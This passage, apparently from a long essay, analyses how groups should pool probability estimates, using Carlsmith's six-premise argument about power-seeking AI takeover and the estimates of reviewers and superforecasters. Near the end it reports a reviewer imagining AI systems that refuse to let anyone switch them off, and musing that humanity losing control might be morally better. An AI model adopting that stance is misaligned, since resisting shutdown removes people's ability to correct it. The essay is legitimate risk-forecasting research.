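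With weights of this kind, members who choose which premises to judge can gain weight on one premise by pretending to have studied only that one. This gives those who want their own opinion to prevail a reason to misreport. Terzopoulou and Endriss find that assigning the premises in advance removes that reason. Members who only want the group to be right have no reason to misreport under either arrangement.

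### When everyone has read the same report

Now suppose the researcher and the regulator have read the same report on both premises and have no other evidence. They both put each premise at 90%, and the correct probability for the conclusion is 81% under either procedure. Multiplying their odds would count the report twice, putting each premise at 81 to 1, or almost 99%, and the conclusion at nearly 98%. The error would be far greater with ten readers, even though they would have no more evidence than two.

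Agreement among readers is still some evidence that they have understood the report correctly, but it can't make up for flaws in the report itself. Suppose that for each premise there is one report, which points toward the truth 75% of the time, and that the two reports are independent. Each member reads each report correctly 90% of the time and otherwise draws the opposite conclusion. A member is then right about a premise with probability

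0.75 × 0.9 + 0.25 × 0.1 = 70%,

the same as in the first example. But even a very large group is right about each premise only 75% of the time, because it almost always follows the report. If both premises are true, premise voting recognises the conclusion in 0.75², or 56%, of cases. With independent errors it would approach 100%.

Conclusion voting also approaches 56%. When both reports point the right way, each member accepts the conclusion with probability 0.9², or 81%, which is enough for a majority. When either report is misleading, hardly anyone accepts the conclusion. So premise voting loses its large advantage, although each member is as accurate as before. That advantage came from members' separate mistakes cancelling out on each premise, and now members mostly make the same mistakes.

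Bovens and Rabinowicz note that a majority can still be more trustworthy than a single voter when members partly follow the same opinion leaders, as long as the leaders' influence isn't too strong.

### Applying the models to an AI risk panel

Members of a panel that assesses Carlsmith's argument will normally read his report first, along with much of the same published research, and they may have learned about AI from the same few communities. Their errors are therefore unlikely to be independent, so the panel's size is a poor measure of how much evidence supports its answer. Adding an engineer with unpublished test results could help more than adding 20 people who have read the same papers.

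Expertise is hard to measure too. The models that give specialists more weight assume that the group knows how accurate each person is, but nobody has a track record on claims about 2070. Professional background is some guide, but misjudging who knows more can produce a large error. If the group in the divided-evidence example mistakenly trusts the regulator on engineering and the researcher on deployment, it gets 50% × 50%, or 25%, which is further from the correct 81% than either equally weighted average.

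The models also take the list of premises as given. Bovens and Rabinowicz point out that voting on the reasons behind a premise can give a different result from voting on the premise itself. Suppose a premise says that companies or armies will deploy dangerous systems. One member expects only companies to do so, another expects only armies to, and a third expects neither. The premise passes two to one if the group votes on it directly, but fails if the group votes separately on companies and armies, because each is rejected two to one. Using Condorcet's theorem to choose between these methods requires specifying how accurate the members are on each version of the question.

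## Experiments on splitting a judgment into parts

The case for pooling premises assumes that people judge the steps of an argument better than they judge its conclusion. Psychologists have been testing this assumption since the 1970s, whereas the voting models take each member's accuracy as given. Most of the experiments use problems with known answers, such as the number of car accidents in a year. This makes accuracy easy to measure, but the problems are very different from Carlsmith's premises.

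### Guessing quantities

Armstrong, Denniston and Gordon (1975), in *The Use of the Decomposition Principle in Making Judgments*, gave 151 Wharton School students up to five quantities to estimate. One was the number of handwritten postcards that Philadelphia high schools had sent to a radio station to win a free rock concert. About half the students estimated the number directly. The others estimated the city's population, the share of people in high school, the share of those students who took part and the number of cards each one wrote. The researchers then multiplied these four estimates.

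The answer was 66.5 million. In one group of students, the median direct guess was off by a factor of 831 and the median decomposed estimate by a factor of 148. Across all groups and questions, splitting did significantly better than direct guessing in nine of 13 comparisons and worse in one. It helped most on the questions students knew the least about. It made little difference for the number of families in the United States, where typical direct guesses were within a factor of 1.4.

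Nearly 20 years later, MacGregor and Armstrong (1994), in *Judgmental Decomposition*, found that the benefit was much less general. They recruited 280 people through a newspaper at the University of Oregon and collected 1,078 estimates of ten quantities. These are five of them, with the factor by which a typical estimate missed:

| Quantity | Direct estimate | Decomposed estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Car accidents in the US per year | 93 | 1.9 |
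| Bushels of wheat grown in the world per year | 46 | 6.9 |
| Circulation of the magazine *TV Guide* | 7.8 | 11 |
| Number of US presidents so far | 1.2 | 1.4 |
| Immigrants from Argentina to the US per year | 4.9 | 47 |

Splitting improved the estimates for five of the six quantities in the millions or billions. It worsened them for three of the four small quantities, although only the result for Argentine immigrants was clearly more than chance.

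MacGregor and Armstrong think splitting works when the whole is hard to estimate, the parts are easier, and the errors in the parts don't all go the same way. If two parts are each 20% too high, their product is 44% too high. With six such parts, the product is about three times the true value. In the immigration problem, the parts weren't easier to estimate, because people disagreed about each part as much as about the total.

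People find very large numbers hard to judge. The journal version of the postcard study printed the answer as 66.5 billion by mistake, and other authors repeated the figure without questioning it. Very small numbers may be hard to judge too. MacGregor and Armstrong give the example of an American's chance of dying of botulism next year, which they put at one in 100 million. Splitting might therefore help someone who thinks an AI catastrophe is very unlikely but can't judge how unlikely. A figure like 5% or 30% isn't extreme in this sense.

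The parts were also quantities like the US population, which most people have some idea of and anyone can look up, whereas nobody can look up the chance that companies will deploy a dangerous AI system.

These experiments compare asking people for a whole quantity with asking for its parts, which is a separate matter from whether to pool or multiply first. MacGregor and Armstrong also reanalysed an earlier study in which 45 people estimated 16 quantities. For six large and uncertain quantities, splitting the question cut the typical error of the group's geometric mean from a factor of 99 to a factor of 3. When the parts are simply multiplied, the geometric mean is the same whether estimates are pooled before or after multiplying, so the gain came entirely from asking about the parts.

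### Splitting a probability

Two experiments in *Conditioned assessment of subjective probabilities* (1996) come closer to a risk estimate. Graduate business students gave probabilities for 32 general-knowledge questions. In the direct version they simply stated a probability for the claim, A. In the other version they considered a related event, B, and said how likely B was, how likely A was if B was true, and how likely A was if B was false. The three answers combine as

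P(A) = P(B) × P(A | B) + P(not B) × P(A | not B).

The combined probabilities were more accurate than the direct ones, as measured by squared distance from the truth. They also changed less when the students filled in the questionnaire again. The paper's explanation is that combining several answers reduces random errors and produces fewer overly extreme probabilities.

This is encouraging for decomposition, but the formula takes a weighted average of two answers, while Carlsmith's argument multiplies six. Suppose B is known to be 50% likely, and the other two answers should both be 50% but contain independent random errors of about 10 percentage points. Their weighted average should be 50%, with an error of about 7 points. Multiplying two premises with the same correct values and errors should give 25%, also with an error of about 7 points. The proportional error is therefore about 28% for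 the product, compared with 20% for each premise. With six such premises, it is about 50%.

*The Reliability of Subjective Probabilities Obtained Through Decomposition* treats this as a general problem, deriving the random error of a decomposed probability from the characteristics of its components and comparing it with the error of a direct answer. In the averaging formula, the error depends partly on how far apart the two conditional answers are. If they are 80% and 20%, overestimating the probability of B by 10 points moves the result by 6 points. If they are 60% and 40%, the same mistake moves it by only 2. An analyst who can choose B should therefore avoid an event that strongly affects the answer and whose probability nobody can judge.

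### Conjunctions and lists

Direct answers are also biased, because people tend to overestimate the chance that several things will all happen. In the best-known example, Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman described a woman called Linda who had cared about social justice as a student. Most people thought she was more likely to be a bank teller and a feminist than a bank teller, which is impossible.

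Maya Bar-Hillel found a similar error with bets on marbles. Most people chose to bet on drawing seven red marbles in a row from a bag that was 90% red, putting each one back, rather than on drawing one red marble from a bag that was half red. The seven draws succeed only 48% of the time. People made the opposite mistake with events that can happen in several ways. They preferred the single draw to seven tries at drawing at least one red marble from a bag that was 10% red, although the seven tries succeed 52% of the time.

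Multiplying would have corrected both mistakes, since everyone knew the probability of each draw. In an argument about AI, the probabilities of the steps are guesses, and they can change with how a question divides the possibilities.

Tversky and Derek Koehler asked people to estimate the chance that a randomly chosen death in the United States had a natural cause. The average answer was 58%. When they asked separately about heart disease, cancer and other natural causes, the answers added up to 73%. Naming the ways an event can happen, which psychologists call unpacking, makes the event seem more likely.

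*Subjective probability assessment in decision analysis* (2005) found a related bias in a method that risk analysts often use, asking people for the probability of each event in a complete list of mutually exclusive events. People's answers move toward an equal probability for every event, which is 50% for a yes-or-no question and 14% for a list of seven outcomes.

Random mistakes can have the same effect. Suppose people judge how likely an event is by recalling past cases, and misremember whether it happened in one case in ten. For an event that happens 5% of the time, they will on average recall it happening in 14% of cases (0.9 × 5% + 0.1 × 95%). For one that happens 95% of the time, they will on average recall 86%, so both estimates move toward 50%.

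To see how this affects a six-step argument, suppose every answer moves a fifth of the way toward an equal split. The table compares three ways of asking. The seven outcomes are a first failure at any one of the six steps, or success at all six.

| | Carlsmith's 2021 values | Six premises at 95% |
|---|---|---|
| Total without the bias | 5% | 74% |
| One yes-or-no question about the conclusion | 14% | 69% |
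| One question listing seven outcomes | 7% | 62% |
| Six yes-or-no questions, multiplied | 4% | 40% |

With Carlsmith's values, asking six separate questions gives the closest estimate, because two of his premises are below 50% and four are above, so the errors partly cancel. If all six premises are very likely, asking the direct question works much better. Someone choosing between the methods would therefore already need a rough idea of the answer.

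### Tests with forecasters and language models

There is little evidence from real forecasts. The online essay *There is Little Evidence on Question Decomposition* looked for tests of multiplying probabilities for yes-or-no events and found almost nothing for or against the method. The essay relies on a 2006 review of research on judgmental forecasting, which found only a few studies that compared decomposed forecasts with a control group. The successes listed in the review involve business data, such as estimating a trend and a seasonal pattern separately. According to the review, splitting can also make forecasts worse if the parts are less familiar than the whole or if the extra questions tire people out.

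The essay suggests that four forecasters could test the method in under six hours by making 70 forecasts, randomly choosing whether to decompose each one. That would be a start, but 35 forecasts per method are probably too few. The usual measure of accuracy is the Brier score, the average squared difference between the probability and the outcome, where 0 is perfect and answering 50% every time gives 0.25. If scores on single questions have a standard deviation of 0.2, the test could miss a very large difference between the methods, of almost 0.1.

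Language models can answer far more questions, and several recent projects have had them split forecasts into parts. *Prompt Engineering Large Language Models' Forecasting Capabilities* (2025) scored a range of prompts against actual outcomes, including one that told the model to break down its forecast. Such a prompt may change how a model reasons, but it doesn't give a group premise probabilities to pool.

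*Automating Forecasting Question Generation and Resolution for AI Evaluation* (2026) tested splitting questions into explicit subquestions. On the full set of main questions, GPT-5 had a Brier score of 0.149 when it did both the research and the forecasting. The research for the subquestions was done two days after the research for the main questions, so the comparison mixes the effect of splitting with the effect of fresher news.

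*From Narrative to Auditable Forecasts* (2026) uses another form of splitting, in which a model starts from a base probability and multiplies the odds by a factor for each relevant circumstance. Two factors that each double the odds raise a base probability of 10% to 31%. The method makes a forecast easy to check, but it can count evidence twice, as can multiplying the odds of two people who have read the same report. If both factors describe the same piece of news, the odds should double only once, which gives 18%.

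*ForecastBench* (2024), a test for language models that includes questions about combinations of two events, also has human forecasts. The researchers calculated the human answers to these questions from people's forecasts for each event, treating the events as independent. We therefore can't tell from the human scores whether people would have done better by judging the combination directly, or how well they would have allowed for a connection between the events.

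These projects based their scores on questions that have resolved, and the quantity and general-knowledge experiments also used questions with known answers. None of the projects or experiments had a panel estimate a long chain of conditional premises and then found out whether the conclusion was true.

### The multiple-stage fallacy

The argument that long chains produce totals that are too low rests mostly on worked examples. Its most forceful proponents have been Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, who both write about the dangers of advanced AI. One often-used example is a 2015 article by the election forecaster Nate Silver, which listed six stages Donald Trump would have to survive to win the Republican presidential nomination. A 50% chance at each stage gave a total of about 2%. Trump won the nomination the following year.

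Yudkowsky and Soares blame failing to condition on earlier stages and avoiding probabilities near 100%, two habits that also worried Carlsmith. A candidate who has survived five stages is probably stronger than anyone thought at the start, so the probability of surviving the sixth should be above 50%. And someone who never gives a step more than 80% can't give a ten-step claim more than 11%, however strong the evidence for each step. Yudkowsky and Soares also object that a list may treat a stage as necessary when the conclusion could come about without it.

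The Trump forecast did resolve, but it is one case, and critics remember it because it failed. A fair test would collect many such forecasts, including the ones where the unlikely event didn't happen. Defenders of the method also point out that the chain rule is a theorem. If the total is wrong, some of the probabilities are wrong or the list is missing something, and a critic should be able to say which.

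In the discussion of Carlsmith's draft report, one commenter with forecasting experience said that good forecasters often split questions this way, though the longest chain they could remember using had four steps. They thought it worked in geopolitics because people are too quick to expect dramatic consequences, such as a war after a clash between two countries. Considering each step that would have to follow usually lowers the estimate. On this view, the method helps because it lowers the estimate, but whether it lowers it too far depends on how inflated the direct estimate was.

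Carlsmith similarly replied that refusing to split a claim can hide how much it requires. He also challenged his critics to name the routes to catastrophe that his premises missed. He saw the first premise as a fairly weak requirement, and thought that almost any disaster of the kind he had in mind would involve the last three. He therefore considered the second and third premises, about incentives and the difficulty of building safe systems, the most likely to be false in a future where catastrophe still happened. He didn't think such cases made up more than about half of the total risk.

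If they did make up half, his 5% would become 10%, which is a large correction but still far from the estimates of people who consider catastrophe likely. Carlsmith expected most of those people to disagree much more with his probabilities for the premises than with his decision to use premises.

### What has to go wrong, and what has to go right

Eli Lifland, a forecaster who reviewed Carlsmith's report, objected that it focuses on how a catastrophe would happen instead of how we would reach safety. He compared reaching safety to playing a strategy board game, where players look for positions from which they can expect to win. A good position for humanity might be one where the main developers have agreed to slow down, or where safe AI systems can stop dangerous ones.

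Lifland accepted that the two framings should lead to the same probability, but he thought Carlsmith's premises encourage readers to imagine one dangerous AI system, or one set of them, and ask whether it would take over. Humanity is safe only if every developer avoids releasing such a system. If 20 developers each have an independent 5% chance of releasing one that takes over, the chance that at least one does is 64%. A reader who thinks about a single developer could miss this. Bar-Hillel's marble experiment suggests that readers might make this mistake, since people underestimated their chances of succeeding at least once in seven tries.

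Soares similarly complained that Carlsmith presents the risk as conjunctive, requiring many things to go wrong, when it might be more natural to see it as disjunctive, with many ways to go wrong. If catastrophe requires six failures, each with a conditional probability of 70%, its probability is 12%, but if safety requires six successes with those same probabilities, the probability of catastrophe is 88%.

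In reply, Carlsmith agreed that it matters whether we reach a state where nobody will deploy systems that take power from humanity. But he thought estimating the chance of a good future would be too broad, because it would include human misuse of safe AI, disappointing futures without any obvious disaster, and dangers unrelated to AI. Lifland agreed that dangers unrelated to AI were outside the scope, but still thought it worth asking which states would be stable enough to prevent a catastrophe. Carlsmith had also restated his argument in positive terms in an appendix, as a check on the framing.

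People can use this framing without reaching a low total. Lifland used Carlsmith's six premises and reached 30%, six times Carlsmith's original figure. He put the chance of an existential catastrophe involving AI in any way at 35–40%, so the scenario described by the premises he had criticised accounted for most of his overall estimate.

Listing many routes to disaster can cause the opposite error. If there are ten independent routes, each with a true probability of 2%, a disaster is 18% likely. Someone uncomfortable with such small numbers might give each route 5%, which raises the total to 40%. The unpacking experiment suggests that a list of routes will often have this effect. To decide which list to use, we need to know which things are necessary for a catastrophe and which are alternative routes to one, and that is mostly a question about AI and the people who build it.

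### Errors that a larger group removes

A group can reduce random errors by adding members. Suppose 25 people estimate six premises and each answer has an independent random error of 20% of its correct value. The product of one person's six estimates will typically be off by about 50%. The group's result will typically be off by about 10%, whether the group takes the arithmetic mean for each premise and multiplies the means or takes the arithmetic mean of its members' products. Random error of this kind is therefore no reason to prefer either procedure.

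Adding more people doesn't correct an error that everyone shares. If all 25 people avoid high numbers, the total will stay too low however many others with the same habit join them. Pooling the conclusions won't help either if each person gets their conclusion by multiplying, because every product already contains the error.

A group can escape this bias by asking people for the conclusion directly, but people tend to overestimate conjunctions. It could also ask for both the premises and the conclusion and compare the results. MacGregor and Armstrong describe an earlier experiment in which people estimated a quantity by two methods and then reconsidered. Most settled on a figure between the two results. That compromise is sensible if the methods err in opposite directions, but it will be too low if both results are too low.

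### Which procedure people prefer

The psychologist Jean-François Bonnefon has studied which procedure people want a group to use when a vote on the premises and a vote on the conclusion disagree, as they did for the three judges. These preferences matter to a court or committee that needs people to accept its decisions. They aren't evidence of accuracy, since people may prefer a procedure for the verdict it produces or because they think a group owes people its reasons. To find out which procedure is more accurate, an experimenter has to count how often each one gets the right answer in cases where the answer is known.

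People are also poor judges of whether a method has helped them. MacGregor and Armstrong asked participants for the probability that their estimate was within 10% of the truth. For the world's wheat harvest, splitting the problem reduced the typical error from a factor of 46 to a factor of 7, but average confidence only rose from 19% to 20%. For the number of US presidents, typical errors were small with both methods, but confidence was 64% among people who answered directly and 35% among those who worked through the parts.

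## What happened when panels estimated Carlsmith's premises

Two panels have answered Carlsmith's six questions, and many of their individual answers are public. The questions have a 2070 deadline, so the answers can't yet show which way of pooling is more accurate. They do show how much the two methods' results differ and which is higher.

### The reviewers and the superforecasters

*Reviews of "Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?"* (Carlsmith, 2021) contains comments on Carlsmith's draft from reviewers invited by Open Philanthropy. Twelve of these reviews are now public. Most of the reviewers were philosophers or worked on AI risk. Two of them, a software engineer at an AI research team and an academic computer scientist, stayed anonymous. An economist also wrote a review but declined to publish it. Carlsmith added Lifland's review in October 2022 and Ben Levinstein's in July 2023.

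In its survey form, *Alignment report reviewer questions*, Open Philanthropy asked for rough probabilities to get "a loose sense" of what each reviewer thought, so small differences between answers mean little. After the six premises, it asked for the overall probability of an existential catastrophe "from scenarios where all of 1-6 are true". A consistent reviewer's total should therefore equal the product of their six premise probabilities, with nothing added for other routes to catastrophe. The form also listed Carlsmith's own numbers just before the question about the total, which may have pulled some answers towards his.

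For the second panel, Open Philanthropy recommended a $231,000 contract with Good Judgment. In September 2022, twenty-one superforecasters, ten of them classed as AI experts, each filled in a very similar survey alone. Good Judgment then put the questions on a platform where the forecasters could challenge each other and change their answers, and other superforecasters joined in. It reopened the questions for a last round in May 2023 and took the median of everyone's latest forecasts.

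### A gap that changed direction

The 0.2% and 1% in the opening section come from the May 2023 medians. These differ from the earlier medians from September, before the forecasters had talked to each other.

| | September 2022 | May 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Powerful systems feasible | 67.5% | 80% |
| 2. Strong incentives | 85% | 90% |
| 3. Much harder to make safe | 50% | 58% |
| 4. $1 trillion of damage | 30% | 25% |
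| 5. Humanity loses power | 13.5% | 5% |
| 6. The loss is a catastrophe | 76.5% | 40% |
| Product of these medians | 0.9% | 0.2% |
| Median overall figure | 0.25% | 1% |

In the September round, the panel's median overall estimate was less than a third of the product of its median estimates for the premises. In the May round that followed, it was about five times the product. Between the two rounds, the panel became more confident in the first three premises and much less confident in the last three. These changes cut the product to about a quarter of its earlier value, while the median overall estimate quadrupled.

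Each gap could come from the order of pooling and multiplying, or from forecasters stating totals that differ from the product of their own premise estimates. Telling these causes apart requires the individual answers, which are public for September but not for May.

In September, 18 of the 21 forecasters gave a usable number for every premise and for the total. The medians of their premise answers multiply to 1.3%. Multiplying each person's six answers first and then taking the median of the 18 products gives 0.20%. The median of their stated totals is 0.25%. So almost all of the September gap came from the order of pooling and multiplying, rather than from people stating totals that didn't match their premises.

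In May the gap ran in the opposite direction, so that explanation can account for it only if the forecasters' answers had come to fit together quite differently. They may have, since new people joined and many forecasters may have revised their views. More forecasters may also have given totals well above the products of their own premise estimates. The May medians are compatible with both possibilities.

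### Did people's totals match their products?

Good Judgment's survey had one question that the invited reviewers didn't get. It described the multiple-stage fallacy and asked forecasters whether their multiplied figure differed significantly from the probability they would have given directly, and if so in which direction.

Of the 18 forecasters, 15 gave a total within a factor of two of the product of their premise estimates. This is weaker evidence of consistency than it seems, because some of them probably got their total by multiplying. Ben Garfinkel, one of the invited reviewers, wrote that his answers "imply" 0.4%, so his total isn't an independent check on the product.

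Among the exceptions, one AI expert gave the last three premises 7%, 5% and 6% and put the total at 5%, although the expert's six answers multiply to 0.007%. This would make sense if the expert overlooked that each premise is conditional on the earlier ones and gave the unconditional probability of each event. The total would then be at its upper limit, because the probability of all six events can't exceed that of the least likely one, 5%.

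Another expert put the overall probability at 15%, but that person's premise probabilities multiply to 0.4%. The same explanation fails here because the expert gave one premise only 10%, and the chance that all six hold can't be higher than the chance that any one does. The 15% may include catastrophes that don't fit the premises, although the question excluded them. A third expert gave two sets of answers for two definitions of one term. Carlsmith averaged the two sets, and the product of averaged premise probabilities need not equal the average of the overall probabilities.

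A forecaster outside the group of 18 recorded a total of "20% or around 0%". That forecaster's probabilities for the premises multiply to 0.0002%, so only the "around 0%" could have come from multiplying them.

A few people like this can shift the arithmetic mean a lot. The 18 products average 1.6% and the 18 stated totals average 2.6%. The experts who stated totals of 5% and 15% account for all of the difference.

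Daniel Kokotajlo, one of the invited reviewers, gave an overall estimate of 65%, but his estimates for the premises multiply to 44%. In the discussion of *Reviews of "Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?"*, he explained that his real view was more pessimistic than the multiplied numbers, for reasons related to the multiple-stage fallacy. He also found that splitting the argument into premises didn't help his intuitions. Pooling the premises would count him at 44% rather than 65%.

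### The 6% by 2200

Good Judgment also asked the superforecasters a question outside Carlsmith's list: whether, if artificial general intelligence (AGI) exists by 2070, humanity will go extinct or have its future potential drastically curtailed by 2200 because it lost control of AGI. The median in May 2023 was 6%. This question differs from Carlsmith's in several ways, so the 6% does not by itself show that the panel's real estimate was far above both 0.2% and 1%.

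The 6% is conditional on AGI arriving, and the panel's median probability of AGI by 2070 was 40%. Multiplying the two gives 2.4%, though the product of two medians need not equal the median of the panelists' individual products. The panel's deadline for the catastrophe is also 130 years later than Carlsmith's, so its estimate includes later disasters that his total doesn't count.

AGI differs from the systems in Carlsmith's first premise, which the panel thought 80% likely to be feasible by 2070. If the forecasters took AGI to mean something more powerful, they should have thought a catastrophe more likely given AGI than given Carlsmith's systems. The question also covers any loss of control, including one that doesn't follow Carlsmith's steps.

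Some of the difference between 2.4% and 1% could still come from forecasters giving higher answers to a single direct question than to a chain of premises. To measure that effect, Good Judgment would have had to ask both the direct question and the chain about the same systems, kind of catastrophe and deadline.

### The invited reviewers, one by one

Nine of the 12 invited reviewers gave a single number for every premise. The table shows their answers in per cent, with the premises numbered as before.

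| Reviewer | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | Product | Stated total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kokotajlo | 77 | 90 | 75 | 90 | 95 | 98 | 44 | 65 |
| Lifland | 65 | 90 | 75 | 90 | 80 | 95 | 30 | 30 |
| Levinstein | 75 | 65 | 65 | 80 | 50 | 90 | 11 | 12 |
| Nanda | 65 | 50 | 70 | 63 | 64 | 98 | 9.0 | 9 |
| Tarsney | 55 | 80 | 50 | 40 | 50 | 80 | 3.5 | 3.5 |
| Anonymous engineer | 90 | 50 | 80 | 10 | 90 | 70 | 2.3 | 2 |
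| Aschenbrenner | 25 | 80 | 40 | 65 | 20 | 50 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Garfinkel | 30 | 80 | 15 | 50 | 30 | 75 | 0.4 | 0.4 |
| Thorstad | 75 | 20 | 0.1 | 30 | 0.5 | 98 | 0.00002 | 0.00002 |

The totals range from 65% to one in five million, and with so much disagreement, the choice of pooling method changes the result. The next table applies both methods to these nine people and to the 18 superforecasters' answers from September 2022. Conclusion-based pooling appears twice, once with the product of each person's premise estimates and once with the total they stated.

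| Panel and rule | Premises pooled, then multiplied | Products pooled | Stated totals pooled |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reviewers, arithmetic mean | 5.6% | 11% | 14% |
| Reviewers, median | 9.6% | 3.5% | 3.5% |
| Reviewers, geometric mean of odds | 4.6% | 1.3% | 1.4% |
| Superforecasters, arithmetic mean | 1.1% | 1.6% | 2.6% |
| Superforecasters, median | 1.3% | 0.20% | 0.25% |
| Superforecasters, geometric mean of odds | 0.47% | 0.04% | 0.16% |

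All these figures weight people equally. They exclude anyone who left a blank or gave a range or two alternative answers, so each row compares the same people throughout. A few of the superforecasters' answers are exactly 0% or 100%. The geometric mean of odds doesn't work with those values, so for that rule the table replaces them with 0.05% and 99.95%. Using 0.001% and 99.999% instead would change the 0.47% to 0.55% and the 0.04% to 0.03%.

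In both panels, pooling the premises first lowers the result under the arithmetic mean and raises it under the other two rules. So the same reviewers' estimates can be used to argue that premise-based pooling understates the risk or overstates it, depending on the rule.

With arithmetic means, averaging the members' final probabilities gives a higher result than averaging each premise and multiplying the averages, as the covariance identity predicts for a group whose members tend to be high on several premises at once. Kokotajlo and Lifland, who gave every premise at least 65%, account for almost three-quarters of the reviewers' average final probability. Three superforecasters account for about 90% of the superforecasters' average. Averaging each premise separately lowers the result because these people's high answers are averaged with the other members' lower ones on all six premises.

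Multiplying the medians gives a different result because most people strongly doubt at least one premise, but not the same one. The anonymous engineer gave only 10% to a trillion dollars of damage, but 90% to the loss of human power that might follow. Garfinkel's lowest answer was 15%, for the difficulty of making systems safe. The median doesn't depend on how low such an answer is, so the group's value for each premise stays fairly high. The reviewers' medians multiply to 9.6%, and only three of the nine reviewers have a product above that. Among the superforecasters, only three of 18 have a product above 1.3%.

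The geometric mean of odds is very sensitive to one reviewer, the philosopher David Thorstad. Without him, pooling the products would give 5.2% instead of 1.3%, and pooling the premises would give 10% instead of 4.6%. His very low total comes mainly from two answers, 0.1% and 0.5%. Those answers should count if he meant them literally, but the survey asked only for rough impressions.

Garfinkel found it hard to judge the premise about a trillion dollars of damage separately from the one about humans losing power. The damage could come from a financial crash, a leaked virus, a bad economic policy or political unrest, and these imply very different things about what the AI systems might do next. He would have preferred to skip the damage premise and estimate the loss of power directly.

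If we merge those two premises for all nine reviewers, the median-based figure falls from 9.6% to 6.1% and the figure based on the arithmetic mean rises from 5.6% to 6.0%.

### Reviewers who reject the list of premises

These calculations leave out three of the invited reviewers, including Soares, whose overall estimate was the highest of all. In *Comments on Carlsmith's "Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?"*, he regrouped the argument into three premises. He gave 85% to powerful systems becoming feasible in time, 95% to a version of the claim that safety is difficult, and 95% to catastrophe given the other two, which multiply to 77%.

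He thought even that was a bit low. He had made the estimates quickly, suspected he hadn't allowed enough for the multiple-stage fallacy, and saw some risk in scenarios the three premises didn't cover.

Conclusion-based pooling can include him. Adding his 77% to the nine products raises the arithmetic mean from 11% to 18%, the median from 3.5% to 6.3% and the geometric mean of odds from 1.3% to 2.3%. Premise-based pooling over Carlsmith's six questions can use only his first answer. If the group pools only complete sets of answers, it leaves him out and its estimate stays at 5.6% under the arithmetic mean. Someone reading that figure couldn't tell that one of the ten people thought catastrophe more likely than not, for reasons the six questions didn't cover.

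The other two omissions work in the opposite direction, so people who don't give a number for every premise aren't always the most worried. David Wallace left the sixth premise blank and put the total at 2%. The anonymous computer scientist gave no answer on the difficulty of making systems safe, gave bounds such as "more than 80%" for other premises, and put the total below 0.001%. One of the superforecasters also left the difficulty premise blank and put the total well below 0.5%.

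We could use every answer from all 12 reviewers by skipping the blanks and replacing each bound with its limit, such as 80% for "more than 80%". Arithmetic means then give 5.0% from the premises and 17% from the stated totals, while medians give 8.9% and 2.8%. As before, the premises give the lower figure with means and the higher figure with medians, but each premise value now comes from a slightly different group of reviewers.

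A better way to include Soares is to merge the steps into two questions everyone can answer: whether powerful systems will become feasible by 2070, and how likely catastrophe is if they do. The nine reviewers' answers to the second question follow from their last five premises, and Soares's is 95% × 95%, or about 90%. The arithmetic means of all ten people's answers to the two questions multiply to 15%, fairly close to the 18% from pooling their conclusions. Soares didn't require strong incentives as a separate step, so his 90% may cover some futures that the others' answers leave out.

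The group loses detail this way. It would no longer have an estimate for the difficulty of making systems safe, which Garfinkel considered his most important disagreement with Carlsmith. A panel could publish both versions and say who is missing from the more detailed one.

### A premise about values

The superforecasters' median for the sixth premise, that humanity's loss of power would be an existential catastrophe, was 40% in May 2023. Replacing only that median with Carlsmith's 95% would raise the product of their medians from 0.2% to 0.5%.

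A median describes this group badly because its estimates were split. In September 2022, 20 of the superforecasters gave a usable number for the sixth premise. Nine said 95% or more, seven said 20% or less, and four fell in between. In a group this divided, a few new members or changed minds can move the median from one camp towards the other, so the drop from 76.5% to 40% may not mean that the typical forecaster became half as sure.

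Some of the disagreement could be about facts, such as whether the AI systems would kill people or leave them alone, and some probably reflects different readings of the question. Part of it is also about what would make a future good. Garfinkel, who gave 75%, imagined AI systems that care about human welfare and equality but refuse to let anyone switch them off. He compared them to a benign dictator. He thought people today might even prefer such rulers if human values are likely to get worse over time.

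He also suggested that humans who stay in control might enslave AI systems, create many that suffer, or allow far fewer of them to exist than would be best. If so, losing power by accident could be morally better than keeping it. Carlsmith likewise saw the sixth premise as substantially ethical, which made him less willing to defer to the superforecasters on it.

Whether a group should pool such answers depends on what it wants to know. Suppose two people agree on a 10% chance of humanity losing power and on exactly what the AI systems would do afterwards. One values human control and gives the sixth premise 95%. The other thinks the systems' own civilisation would be just as valuable and gives it 5%. Averaging their answers yields 50% for the premise and 5% for a catastrophe. But the two disagree only about how to value the outcome, so no future observation could show that 5% was a good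 forecast.

A group can pool the first five premises to get a probability that humanity loses power, and then report separately how its members would judge that outcome. If it also multiplies the sixth premise into its forecast, a reader can't separate doubts about AI from doubts about ethics. People are often unsure which values are right and can express that in probabilities, and a foundation dividing its money between AI risk and other causes must give the sixth premise some weight, even if only implicitly. These are good reasons to record the group's answers on that premise, but weaker reasons to include them in the forecast.

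With only the first five premises, the nine reviewers' arithmetic means give 6.7% when the premises are pooled and 12% when the conclusions are pooled. Leaving out the sixth premise also allows Wallace to be included again, which changes the figures to 6.6% and 11%. For the 18 superforecasters, the figures are 1.8% and 2.1%, closer together than the 1.1% and 1.6% for all six premises. The sixth premise widens their gap because the three superforecasters with the highest products all gave that premise a probability of 98% or 99%.

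### Answers from 2021 to 2023

These numbers record what particular people thought at the time. Most of the invited reviewers answered in 2021, and the superforecasters gave their first answers two months before OpenAI released ChatGPT. Aschenbrenner put the chance of powerful planning systems becoming feasible by 2070 at 25%, and Wallace put it at 10%. A panel today might give a very different estimate, and every total depends on it. Updating only that premise would not be enough, because people who expect the systems much sooner may also expect less time to make them safe.

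Newer surveys can inform some parts of the argument. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) asked experts two linked questions, whether AGI will exist before 2100 and, if so, when. The median answers were 80% and 2050. If the second answer means a 50% chance of AGI by 2050, given that it arrives before 2100, multiplying the two probabilities gives about 40% for AGI by 2050, though the median of the experts' own unconditional probabilities could be different. Both questions concern when AGI arrives, so they bear at most on Carlsmith's first premise.

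## What mixing answers from different respondents does to the estimate

An analyst can also combine a panel's answers by taking one person's probability for the first step of the argument, another person's for the second, and so on, then multiplying them to get a synthetic estimate. In *‘Dissolving’ AI Risk* (2022), Bates made 5,000 such estimates from the answers of 42 people. His headline figure for the risk of catastrophe was 1.6%, although almost everyone in the survey thought the risk was higher.

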